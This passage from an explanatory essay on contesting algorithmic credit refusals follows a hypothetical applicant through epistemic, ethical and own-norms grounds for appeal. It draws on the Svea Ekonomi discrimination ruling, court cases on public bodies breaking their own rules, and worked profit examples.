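Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, meaning true information outside the model's features that would reverse the decision if the lender counted it. The refusal was correct given the features the model used but is incorrect once the contract is added, so Ana doesn't have to find fault with the lender's data or model. Bellovin's *Case Study*, a set of lecture slides on US credit-reporting law, gives another example: a tab at a local shop that somebody pays off promptly every month but nobody reports to a credit bureau. Yaojun's diagnosis is also overruling evidence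 if the hospital's model didn't use it.

The lender might reply that it applies the same features to everybody. Freiesleben and colleagues answer with the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. It requires us to base our beliefs on all the available evidence. There is also a practical argument for the principle, because people can always ignore free information they receive before a decision, so on average the information can't make the decision worse.

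Suppose 100 applicants to Ana's lender have her features, and 25 of them also have a contract like hers. If 86% of those 25 would repay, and 74% of the whole group would, then 70% of the other 75 would. If the lender can't tell the two groups apart, it refuses all 100 and earns nothing. If it asks about contracts, it can approve the 25 who have one and expect to earn 5 × 0.86 − 4 = 0.30 units on each, or 7.5 units in total. Freiesleben and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the number of decisions that are wrong in fact. That version doesn't hold for every threshold, but the argument from profit does.

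It does assume that the information is free and that the lender knows how to interpret it, and neither is likely. Ana's loan is worth 0.30 units to the lender, so if reading and verifying her contract costs more than that, the lender is better off ignoring it. The lender also can't look up the figure of 0.86, because nobody has trained a model on applicants' future contracts. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this reverses the usual roles, because Ana now has to explain how much the contract should change the lender's estimate. They expect the two sides to negotiate.

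Ana also chooses what to send. She will mention her new job but may not mention that her rent is about to double. The principle of total evidence applies to her rent too, so the lender should ask how often people repay when they volunteer a contract and nothing else. That rate could well be below 0.86. A lender that takes new evidence seriously will therefore want to ask its own questions, and some applicants will look worse after the review than before it.

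Freiesleben and colleagues rank overruling evidence above the other kinds because they think it brings an applicant closest to showing that the decision was factually wrong. Ana's contract can't settle whether she will default, as drafts might settle whether the student cheated, because 14 in every 100 people in her position would still default. But it does show that she should be approved on the fuller evidence, which is all she needs under the lender's policy. The contract is still harder to use than a correction to her file. Once she proves that the default on her file isn't hers, the lender's model can calculate the new probability, but with the contract she and the lender have to agree on one.

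### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong Ana?

If 30 of 100 equally good models would have approved Ana, she may feel that her refusal was arbitrary and that this alone gives her grounds for complaint, whether or not the refusal was correct. Frohnapfel and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, calling such arbitrariness highly problematic when a decision has serious consequences for someone. But Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) that an isolated arbitrary decision need not morally wrong the person it misclassifies.

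Creel and Hellman first ask what Ana's complaint could mean. She can hardly mean that the lender followed no rule, because the model is a rule and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data. She might mean that the rule serves the lender's own purpose badly. To show that, she would have to show that, on the available evidence, a different rule would make the lender more money overall. One misjudged applicant isn't enough, since any usable rule will misjudge somebody. Even if she succeeded, her complaint would be that the lender isn't pursuing its own profits efficiently enough, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think that it owes her this.

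If Ana argues that the lender should treat like cases alike, she is only repeating her original complaint that the lender served its own purpose badly. People are alike or different only with respect to some purpose, and here the purpose is to pick out profitable borrowers. A lender that treats two equally profitable applicants differently serves that purpose badly.

Creel and Hellman accept that some refusals wrong people for reasons other than arbitrariness. A lender that turns Ana down because of her race wrongs her by discriminating, even if doing so is profitable. A lender that announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants who relied on the announcement.

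One reply is that Ana can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds without claiming that she was wronged. She can argue that it was probably a mistake, and a lender that wants good customers has its own reasons to listen. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on this when they appeal to the lender's commitment to lend to people who will repay. The reply works as long as the lender gains more from correcting the mistake than it spends. If checking Ana's contract costs more than the 0.30 units her loan would bring in, checking is against the lender's interests, and she needs some other reason why it should.

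Ana could look for that reason in the harm the refusal does to her. The lender can usually justify that harm by pointing to the loss it expects if it lends to her. This justification is much weaker if equally good models disagree about whether there would be a loss, because the lender can then say only that it had to choose some model. Creel and Hellman agree that people should take account of others when their actions affect them. They deny only that this creates a duty to be good at pursuing one's own aims. So Ana may have a fair complaint that the lender gave her interests too little weight, which is an ethical ground. The disagreement among the models would be part of her evidence for it.

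Creel and Hellman are concerned with scale. When many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, one person can lose access to a whole area of life, such as credit or work. They think such exclusion needs a justification whether or not the algorithm is arbitrary, and that it cannot be justified if the algorithm is arbitrary. The risk is obvious in lending, because lenders share sources. If a credit bureau records a namesake's default in Ana's file, every lender that consults that bureau will see it.

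Disagreement between models can protect her here. Suppose five other lenders have the same threshold and each picks its own model at random from the set in which 30% approve her. The chance that at least one of them approves her is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five use the model that has already refused her, the chance is zero.

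## When is an accurate decision unfair?

Imagine Ana looks for a mistake and finds none. Her file is correct, she has no further facts to offer, and 74 of every 100 women with her features would repay. Then she learns that the lender's model uses sex as a feature, and that the same file marked "male" would have scored 0.83, which was enough to get the loan.

The 0.83 may also be accurate, meaning that 83 in 100 men with those finances would repay. If so, the refusal is correct on the evidence, and any complaint Ana has must be an ethical one. (The choice of which sex scores higher in this example is arbitrary. In a Finnish case described below, men scored lower than women.)

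Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of what is true on average of a group she belongs to, as opposed to taste-based discrimination, which comes from prejudice. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, distinguish the two by which part of the decision causes the different treatment. A lender that disliked lending to women could use an accurate model and still set the threshold at 0.85 for women and 0.80 for men. Ana's lender uses one threshold for everybody, so the difference comes entirely from the prediction.

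### "If you had been a man"

Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual like Ana's can be a basis for demanding that a lender revoke its decision. The lender might reply that a much smaller change, such as paying 200 off her credit card, would also have got her the loan. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change by the employer's measure. He would also have been hired if he were white. They think Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race, because nobody has a neutral way to measure which change is smaller. In Ana's case, it is similarly hard to say how much credit card debt is equivalent to a change of sex.

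On their view, a counterfactual matters for contestation if it changes a feature the decision maker shouldn't use and the result depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review. Ana's 0.83 is comfortably above the 0.80 threshold. A score of 0.801 that fell below 0.80 whenever the lender retrained the model would be weaker support. But sex doesn't have to be the main reason for the refusal. Even if her short credit history lowered her score more, the lender would still have approved a man with the same history.

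Testing one characteristic at a time can miss unfairness that appears only when characteristics are combined. Suppose that marking Ana's file "male" had raised her score only to 0.78, and marking it as belonging to the ethnic majority had raised it only to 0.77, but making both changes had raised it to 0.82. Someone who ran only the single tests would see nothing wrong, although a man from the majority with her finances would have got the loan. Huang and Grote point out that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. A lender that chooses which results to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones. Researchers have begun to study such combinations in lending. Rovatsos (2023), for example, examines access to microfinance by gender, age, marital status and single parenthood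 together.

Ana's counterfactual doesn't show whether the model disadvantages women as a group. Among applicants with long credit histories, the same model might score women higher than men, so that the lender approves 60% of each sex overall. Ana would still have a complaint, because loans to other women don't help her. Conversely, a lender might approve far fewer women than men because their incomes differ, even if changing the sex on any single file would not change the decision.

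### Why a true difference might not count

The counterfactual helps Ana only if the lender shouldn't use sex. Huang and Grote describe such characteristics as having no legitimate connection to merit, but here sex does predict repayment, so she needs another reason why the lender shouldn't use it. She argues that the lender treated her worse because of her sex, and that some characteristics shouldn't reduce a person's opportunities even when they are informative.

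What the classification does to people in a particular society is a more promising defence of the second premise than the fact that Ana didn't choose her sex. Nobody chooses their age either, and many people accept that lenders may consider it. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's theory that wrongful discrimination is a form of disrespect. Sahlgren explains the wrong by the harm a practice does, the demeaning message it expresses and the stigma it reinforces. Marking women down as borrowers fits that description where people have long treated women as unfit to handle money.

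The same account explains why some odd classifications seem less troubling. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025) reports that Kreditech, a German company, found that a particular font on an applicant's devices was an important variable in its scoring. Users of that font may be annoyed to lose points for it, but they aren't a group that people look down on.

Sahlgren accepts that in some limited cases discrimination might be morally neutral if the decision maker keeps it secret, but argues that other principles, such as trust and accountability, require openness anyway. Still, it would be strange if Ana's complaint got weaker the better her lender hid its method. That seems a good reason for her to base the complaint on the fact that she lost a loan because of her sex, as well as on the message her refusal sends.

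### Proxies

The lender could respond by deleting sex from its data. "If you had been a man, you would have been approved" would then be false, because the model would have no record of Ana's sex to change. But the model might learn that people who have taken a year off work repay slightly less often, and nearly everyone in its records who did so might be a mother. Ana can argue that if it is wrong to lower her score for being a woman, it is also wrong to lower it for a feature that matters only because it identifies women.

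Almost every feature carries some information about protected characteristics, so removing them all would leave the lender with almost nothing to predict with. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest asking whether a feature either helps explain the risk or stands in for something that does. Hair length fails this test for lending because it correlates with sex but doesn't cause anyone to default. A postcode passes the test for home insurance, where it stands in for flood risk, but fails it for university admissions.

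Their test is good at exposing proxies that don't reflect a real risk, but it can't settle Ana's complaint. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody knows what truly determines who repays, so she and the lender would have to argue about what is plausible. And if women in her situation repay less often, perhaps because employers dismiss them first, a career break might stand in for a real risk. The lender could then use it under the test, and Ana would still need a moral argument against doing so.

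A proxy complaint also requires more proof. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers screened out using personality tests. He had to show that a better test score would have got him an interview, that his illness caused the low score, and that the illness was irrelevant, or not relevant enough, to the job. Reports from earlier jobs helped him with the last point, but another applicant with the same score might have none.

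### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Some rules burden one group more than another without being a proxy for group membership. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has spent less than three years in their current job, because such people default more often, whether they are women or men. If more women than men have interrupted their careers, more women will fail the requirement. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop that sets a minimum height for staff so that they can all reach the high shelves.

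Ana's complaint is that such a rule burdens women much more than men, and that the lender could achieve its aim nearly as well in a less burdensome way. Her complaint doesn't depend on how the lender thinks about women. Just as the shop could buy a stepladder, the lender could count total years in work instead of years in the current job.

A lender can reasonably object that if two groups repay at different rates, almost any accurate rule will approve them at different rates. Equalising approvals would then mean refusing some applicants who are likely to repay or lending to some who are likely to default, and different measures of group fairness can conflict. But it doesn't follow that a neutral rule is always fair.

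The objection refutes the claim that unequal approval rates are unfair in themselves, but not a complaint about a rule that has a good substitute. Ana would still have to check whether the fairer substitute would get her the loan.

### When the risk comes from an earlier wrong

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* describes how a non-profit group tested Upstart, a US online lender. The group submitted applications for three imaginary people who had the same degree, job and income but had attended different colleges. The applicants from Howard University, a historically Black college, and New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, faced significantly higher fees and interest than the applicant from New York University.

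The test can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may have overestimated the risk because of biased data, in which case the applicants can challenge the prediction on epistemic grounds. Or Black and Hispanic graduates may really default more often because they face discrimination elsewhere, in which case the prediction is accurate and the applicants can challenge only its use.

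Deborah Hellman, who wrote *The Algorithmic Leviathan* with Kathleen Creel, uses the term "compounding injustice" for what may be wrong in the second case. She argues that people have a moral reason not to take the effects of an earlier injustice as grounds for disadvantaging its victims further. Suppose Ana's employer has underpaid her for years because she is a woman, and that on a fair salary she would have scored 0.82. Her low income is real and does make repayment less likely, but the lender would be using the effect of an injustice against her as its reason for denying her a loan.

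The obvious objection is that the lender didn't underpay her. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* develops this objection with the example of a bank whose algorithm approves fewer members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which earlier discrimination has damaged. The paper argues that people who call such an algorithm biased often assume that any contribution to an unjust situation is wrong. On other views of structural injustice, many people can together produce an unjust result even though each acts permissibly. The paper adds that nobody should impose a moral demand through law, guidelines or activism if others could reasonably reject it.

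Hellman's principle is narrower than the assumption under attack, because it concerns the reasons a lender acts on rather than everything its decisions help to cause. Other reasons can also outweigh it. The lender would still expect to lose money on Ana's loan, and she might default, which could leave her worse off than a refusal. So the argument seems to support sharing the cost, for example through a smaller loan or a public guarantee, more strongly than it supports requiring this lender to approve her application. Ana would also need evidence that she was underpaid, since her file records her salary but not why it is low.

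### Judged by what other people did

Ana might instead say that she has never missed a payment, and that the lender turned her down because other people missed theirs. She would be appealing to a right to be treated as an individual.

For Eidelson, treating someone as an individual means respecting her as an autonomous person. A decision maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. It should also avoid judging her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them for herself. Ana's payment record is evidence of how she has shaped her life, while her sex isn't. If the lender ignored her record and scored her by sex and age, it would fail to treat her as an individual even if its predictions were well calibrated.

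Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher of discrimination, doubts that individual and statistical evidence differ much. A clean payment record predicts repayment only because most people with clean records have repaid, and Ana's salary and job contract are informative for the same reason. No lender can treat Ana as an individual if that means avoiding generalisations. If it means using all the relevant information reasonably available, that information includes statistics, and her complaint becomes an epistemic one about missing evidence.

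Eidelson's version survives this objection because it requires decision-makers to give weight to a certain kind of evidence and still allows them to generalise. However, if the lender gave Ana's payment record its proper weight and her score was still 0.74, the lender treated her as an individual in Eidelson's sense, and she would do better to object to the use of her sex.

It is also unclear how much a person's choices should count when those choices have little to do with debt. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine an algorithm that refuses a loan because the applicant has an Android phone, and they think one may well call this unfair. Yet the type of phone can be very informative about default risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* cites a study of an e-commerce company in which the gap in default rates between Apple and Android users matched the gap between people with a median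 credit score and people at the 80th percentile.

### The Svea Ekonomi case

A Finnish tribunal considered several of these complaints together in 2018. The lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit in July 2015, when he tried to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. When he asked why he was refused, the company first said it didn't have to give a reason. It then said it had relied on a statistical score, and conceded that such scores could differ significantly from an applicant's own profile and might seem unfair.

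The man had no payment defaults in Svea Ekonomi's records or in the credit register. The lender hadn't asked about his income or looked into his finances. His score depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The system awarded points to each group based on the percentage of its members who had a poor credit history. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

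He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The lender relied on a provision of Finnish law that permits different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. It also cited economic reasons, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Its country manager publicly denied that the lender relied on statistics alone and told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news outlet, that it always assessed each applicant's ability to pay.

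The tribunal ruled against the lender. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018. In the reasoning quoted by Sargeant and Magnusson, the tribunal accepted that lenders seek profit and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that checking creditworthiness means assessing the applicant's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and that a lender can't decide solely on models of how other people behave.

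It then considered each characteristic:

- EU law barred the use of sex as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- Scoring by first language in effect separated people on ethnic lines, without a compelling justification.
- The lender hadn't shown that data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- Age might be a legitimate factor in assessing young people, but the tribunal didn't accept the way this lender had used it.

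The tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited Svea Ekonomi from continuing the practice, backing the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months from notification to comply. The company objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria and said it would appeal, but it never did, and the decision became final. The ombudsman called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and said other lenders used similar scoring.

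The case is only partly an example of an accurate decision that was unfair. The tribunal objected to the use of place of residence largely on epistemic grounds, because it thought the lender had no good evidence that the feature was informative about an individual. The lender had also ignored the applicant's income, which was available evidence. The tribunal's objections to the use of sex and language were different. Although men did default more often than women, the tribunal held that the lender couldn't count this against him.

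Lippert-Rasmussen's point applies to the tribunal's reasoning too, since a person's income is informative only because of how others with similar incomes have behaved. According to AlgorithmWatch, the ruling still allows a lender that has no information about someone's credit history to calculate a statistical score, provided it doesn't base the decision on that score alone.

### What it costs to ignore a predictive fact

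Lenders have to generalise, and when a lender ignores something that predicts repayment, other borrowers may pay for it.

Suppose 100 applicants have Ana's finances and half of them are women. If the model uses sex, the lender approves the 50 men and expects to earn 0.15 units on each, or 7.5 in total. If the lender removes sex and the model finds no proxy for it, everyone scores 0.785 and the lender refuses all 100. Ana still gets no loan, and the 50 men lose loans that most of them would have repaid.

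If 70 of the 100 applicants are men, the shared score is 0.803, so the lender approves everyone and its expected profit falls from 10.5 units to 1.5. Ana gets her loan, but the lender may try to recover the lost profit by charging all its borrowers more. With these numbers, removing sex from the score helps her only if more than two-thirds of the applicants with her finances are men.

Using more information can also help people whom lenders have traditionally excluded. A recent immigrant may have no local credit history but plenty of other data suggesting she will repay. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* reports that a US regulator found Upstart approved applicants with low credit scores about twice as often as a hypothetical comparison lender would have. Yet Upstart's prices also appeared to depend on which college an applicant attended, so one model can widen access to credit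 and still treat some applicants unfairly.

These costs are a strong argument against forbidding lenders to generalise, but a weaker one for letting them use any particular fact, because the cost of leaving a fact out depends on what could replace it. If women with Ana's finances repay less often because more of them have temporary contracts, the lender could record contract type and use that instead of sex. Women with permanent jobs would no longer lose points for a risk they don't share. If the lender collected better data and it didn't fully explain the difference between men and women, someone would have to bear the cost of ignoring what remained, and Ana would argue that her sex is no reason to make her bear it.

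The defence also covers only differences in risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* describes a study of US mortgages that two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guaranteed against default. The guarantee fee depended only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Among borrowers who matched on both, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. The lenders didn't carry the credit risk, so that risk couldn't justify the higher rates. A model built to maximise profit might have learned which customers would accept a worse price, and its predictions could have been accurate.

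## What if the lender broke its own stated norms?

A lender can dismiss a complaint about fairness if it doesn't share the applicant's idea of what is fair. Ana may avoid this problem if she can complain that the lender broke its own policy. Suppose the lender promises in its published policy that a member of staff will review any application scoring from 0.70 to 0.80 before refusing it. Ana scored 0.74. Her file is accurate, and 74 in 100 applicants with her features would repay. The lender refused her four seconds after she applied, and nobody had looked at her application.

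She can contest the refusal by pointing to the policy, her score and the missing review. Proving that the prediction was sound wouldn't help the lender, because she agrees that it was, and her score of 0.74 is what entitles her to a review. The lender should withdraw the refusal and have someone look at her case. The reviewer might ask about her job, learn that she has signed a better contract and approve her. But even if the reviewer finds nothing new and refuses her again, the first refusal still broke the lender's rule.

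Internal criticism judges people by standards they already accept, while external criticism uses standards the critic brings. Ana's objection to the use of her sex was external, since she could make it even to a lender that had never promised to ignore sex.

### Aims, risks and rules

Ana's lender aims to lend to people who will repay. It has accepted a certain level of risk by setting its threshold at 0.80, and it has adopted rules about how it treats applicants, including the promised review. Ana could accuse it of failing to meet any of these three commitments, but the first two accusations rest on the epistemic ground.

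If she argues that refusing her defeats the lender's aim, she has to give the lender reasons to think she will repay. If she argues that the lender accepts applicants as safe as she is, she has to show that her probability of repaying is above 0.80. Both arguments concern her file, the model or facts the model didn't use. To show that the lender skipped the review, she needs the policy and a record of how it handled her application, but no evidence about her finances beyond the score.

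Freiesleben and colleagues nonetheless describe even epistemic challenges as holding decision makers to their own commitments. An applicant who shows an error of fact holds the lender to its aim, and one who shows an error on the evidence holds it to the risk it has accepted. They frame challenges this way because they expect few disputes over algorithmic decisions to reach a court. Applicants will mostly have to negotiate, and they think it is easier to persuade a lender that an applicant is the kind of customer it wants than to change its view of what it owes people. They admit that this works best when both sides want the same thing, and they leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

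A promised review can conflict with the lender's interests. Among every 100 applicants with Ana's features, those with a new contract like hers would bring the lender 7.5 units of profit. Reviewing all 100 to find them would cost 10 units, at 0.10 units each. The lender makes more money by skipping the reviews, so to get one Ana has to appeal to its promise rather than its profits.

The division isn't exact, because a lender can also make promises about its threshold. If it announces a threshold of 0.80 but uses 0.85, it will refuse an applicant who scores 0.82. Nobody disputes her score. She objects that the lender didn't apply the threshold it announced, which is an own-norms ground even though it concerns the level of risk.

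The reason a broken rule wrongs Ana is less obvious. Creel and Hellman argue that a lender may wrong people who relied on its announced criteria. That would cover an applicant who chose this lender because of the review, but it doesn't clearly cover Ana if she first read the policy after the lender refused her. She could still object that the lender reviewed other people with similar scores but not her.

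### Checking a decision against rules

Henin and Le Métayer designed Algocate, an interactive tool for this kind of challenge, which produces arguments for and against a contested decision. The tool relies on a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. As *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view, an explanation describes how the system reached its result, while a justification evaluates the result against a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. A lender explains a refusal by telling an applicant that her debts lowered her score. It justifies the refusal by showing her that its credit policy rules out loans to anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 45%, and that hers is 50%. The policy is a standard outside the algorithm, even though it is the lender's own.

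Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know the rationale for it as well as how the system works. Ana needs the rationale because even a perfect account of how the model arrived at 0.74 wouldn't tell her that she was due a review.

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, treat a contestation as a request to check whether the system followed a formal specification, which they call a compliance contract. An organisation's lawyers and developers would first list the rules that apply to the system and translate them into conditions that a program can test. Staff, and if possible users and regulators, would then discuss and approve the result. For Ana's lender, one condition might be that whenever the lender refuses an applicant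 who scored from 0.70 to 0.80, the log contains a staff review dated before the refusal. To test this, the lender must have kept her score and the log, and must know which version of the system it was running that day. It could test every decision automatically, but Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that testing only the contested ones may take fewer resources.

Turning a norm into testable conditions leaves a lot of room for choice. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority investigated and cleared the airline, partly because its fares within each price tier were comparable to those of earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose turning "comparable" into a rule that fares in a tier must stay within 30% of the average for the same tier,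 route and day over the previous five years. A program can check that, but someone had to choose the 30%, and an airline setting its own limit might choose 50%. Ana's lender could be tempted to define "review" just as loosely, so that an employee who clicks through 300 refusals an hour is logged as having reviewed them all.

Three of the same researchers later worked on *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), which describes a formal dialogue where the organisation and the person affected take turns putting forward arguments. The applicant can argue, for instance, that the lender got a fact wrong, chose the wrong norm or misapplied the right one. She can also argue that the result is unfair, so the framework allows both epistemic and ethical grounds.

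Their examples include fragments of a dispute over a youth loan, which fit together as follows. The lender first claims, without giving a reason, that the application should be refused. The applicant claims the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The lender must now support its claim, and replies that the applicant is over 18 and so can't apply for a youth loan. The applicant could deny being over 18, but instead argues that unemployed people under 25 can apply. If the loan conditions list this as an exception, it overrides the general rule, and for the moment nothing supports the refusal.

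The lender then attacks one of the applicant's premises by citing an identity card that gives an age of 26. Arguments from recorded facts like this are the strongest in the framework, and bare assertions are the weakest. The applicant can still object that the lender misread the card or that the record is wrong. The dialogue ends when one side runs out of answers, and the appeal succeeds only if that side is the lender.

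The applicant's argument could beat the lender's general rule only because an exception outranks a rule. Freiesleben and colleagues think it is sound to build on norms and justifications, but they object that Algocate is hard to use in practice because someone must first specify all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. Few organisations have written down their rules that completely, and their rules can conflict. For example, Ana's lender might also promise every applicant a decision within a minute, which would leave no time for human review. Someone would have to decide which promise takes priority before the software could resolve the conflict.

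Dignum and colleagues allow the parties to dispute the ranking, and even the list of permitted arguments. But they say an automatic arbitrator would need a strict list, so a person would presumably have to settle those disputes. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best when the rules are clear and concern the system's behaviour rather than the outside world. Ana's missing review meets both conditions, so it should be among the easiest cases for their method.

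### When public bodies break their own rules

Courts have long held public bodies to their own rules. In the leading American case, *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), Joseph Accardi was facing deportation. Regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgement in deciding whether to suspend a deportation. Accardi alleged that the attorney general had in effect decided his case in advance by circulating a list of "unsavory characters" with his name on it. The Supreme Court held that he should get a new hearing if he could prove this, even though the board might well turn him down again. But a judge found that the board's members had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Supreme Court let that finding stand.

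The British case of *Lumba* (2011) is closer to Ana's. The Home Office's published policy required officials to presume that foreign prisoners awaiting deportation should be released at the end of their sentences. Between 2006 and 2008, officials secretly followed a policy of detaining nearly all of them instead. The UK Supreme Court ruled that two such men had been detained unlawfully, but awarded each man £1 because officials would have detained them under the published policy too. Ana can likewise win even though a reviewer might have refused her.

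In *Mandalia* (2015), the same court considered the case of a student who had sent the Home Office too few bank statements with his visa application. The Home Office refused him without asking for the rest, although it had instructed its caseworkers to ask. The court held that the refusal was unlawful, and it didn't matter that he had learned of the instructions only afterwards. On this reasoning, Ana wouldn't need to have read the lender's policy before she applied.

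The principle has limits in both countries. Accardi relied on regulations with the force of law, and American courts are more reluctant to enforce informal guidance. British courts let a public body depart from its policy if it has a good reason. Breaking a rule is also a separate matter from reaching the wrong result. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe how Australian law reviews the two separately. In a merits review, the reviewer asks whether an official made the right decision and can substitute a new one. In a judicial review, a court asks only whether the process was lawful, and it can order the official to decide again but can't make the decision itself. Ana's complaint about the missing review resembles a case for judicial review.

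A private lender isn't a public body, so none of these cases binds it. The principle exists partly because officials exercise public power over people who can't go elsewhere, whereas Ana may be able to try another bank. But the concern about treating like cases alike applies to her lender too. It chose the rule and made it public, so it can't easily argue that following it was too much to ask.

### What the lender's own norms can't do for Ana

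Ana can use this ground against a lender whose moral views she doesn't share, because she only has to show what it promised and what it did. For the same reason, it doesn't help her if the lender follows a bad rule. A lender that announced it would score women lower, and then did so, would have broken none of its own norms. Ana would need external criticism to object. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that such criticism should be allowed, since we can't expect people to abide by algorithms whose standards they could reasonably reject.

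French university admissions show that an organisation may achieve little by proving that it followed the rules. The state platform, Parcoursup, receives around 23,000 formal appeals a year. Tajouri and colleagues report that its designers defend it as fully compliant with the law. Most rejected applicants don't dispute this, but object that good students should get into the course of their choice, a norm the system never adopted.

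A lender can also use its norms to dismiss an applicant's evidence. In a dialogue that Tajouri and colleagues wrote to illustrate Henin and Le Métayer's approach, an applicant refused under a 45% debt limit replies that he has just got a permanent job. The lender answers that it must apply the same standard to everyone. A lender that cared only about its written policy could give the same answer to Ana, who offered her new contract as evidence that she would repay.

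Vague norms are little better than none, because a lender that had promised only to "consider every application carefully" could say that the model had done so. Ana also can't cite a norm she doesn't know exists. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule that was never recorded, and found that organisations often don't explain how a rule applies even when the law requires them to. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small and doesn't involve credit decisions, but an applicant who received a notice like that would struggle to show that a lender had misapplied its policy.

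*Transparency as design publicity* proposes that organisations declare what they take to be the relevant considerations behind their algorithms, so that the public can criticise them. The declaration need not persuade everyone, but it would give Ana something to quote if the stated considerations were the real ones. Tajouri and colleagues warn that a stated reason can be strategic, as when a company rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy district and says it wants to support the local economy. American courts guard against this when they review public agencies. Brandes explains that they judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Ana's lender does not face this restriction when it negotiates with her.

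The lender could also delete the promise from its website the day before she applies. She has no complaint under this ground if the lender does so openly, because organisations may revise their policies. If it does so quietly, she needs a dated copy of the old version and a reason why it should still apply to her. If applicants start to win these challenges, the easiest response for a lender is to promise less.

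## Why can the two grounds come apart?

Ana can win on one ground and lose on the other because each depends on something different about the refusal. The table gives an example of every combination.

| | Ethically acceptable | Ethically unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the evidence | Ana's file and the model are accurate. She scores 0.74, and the lender treats everyone with her finances the same way. | The model is accurate but uses sex as a feature. Ana scores 0.74, and a man with her finances would score 0.83. |
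| Wrong on the evidence | A credit bureau puts a namesake's default in Ana's file despite reasonable checks. She scores 0.74 instead of 0.88, and the lender corrects the mistake when she reports it. | The lender marks women down because it wrongly believes they repay less often. Ana scores 0.74 instead of 0.88. She would in fact have defaulted. |

Ana has an epistemic ground in the bottom row and an ethical ground in the right-hand column. In the top-left case she has neither, even if she is one of the 74 in 100 who would have repaid. People will disagree about where some cases belong. For example, anyone who thinks a threshold of 0.80 is itself unfair would move the top-left case to the right-hand column.

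In the bottom-right case, refusing Ana avoided a loss of 4 units, but the refusal still fails both tests. The lender was right only by luck, since 88 in 100 women with her true data would repay. It also lowered her score because of her sex, which would be just as objectionable if she had gone on to repay.

### Two districts

The top-right case involves one applicant, but accurate predictions can also produce an objectionable pattern of refusals. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts, North and South. All the applicants have the same income, debts and payment record, and differ only in postcode. In North, 90% of applicants would repay, compared with 75% in South. As before, the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so its threshold for lending is a 0.80 probability of repayment.

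If the model uses postcode, it gives everyone in North 0.90 and everyone in South 0.75. The lender approves all of North and refuses all of South. If the model ignores postcode, it gives everyone the average, 0.825, and the lender approves all 2,000.

| | Using postcode | Ignoring postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 100 | 350 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 750 | 0 |
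| Decisions wrong in fact | 850 | 350 |
| Profit | 900 − 400 = 500 | 1,650 − 1,400 = 250 |

Using postcode doubles the lender's profit and more than doubles its mistakes. Yet every refusal is correct on the evidence, because the repayment rate in South is 0.75, which is below the threshold. An applicant from South who claimed that the lender had misjudged her chance of repaying would lose.

She could complain instead about who suffers from the mistakes. The lender refuses all 750 good payers in South and none of the 900 in North. Its mistakes in North all give people loans that they will default on, while its mistakes in South all deny loans to people who would have repaid. The lender can't answer this complaint by showing that its predictions are accurate, since it refused everyone in South because of those predictions.

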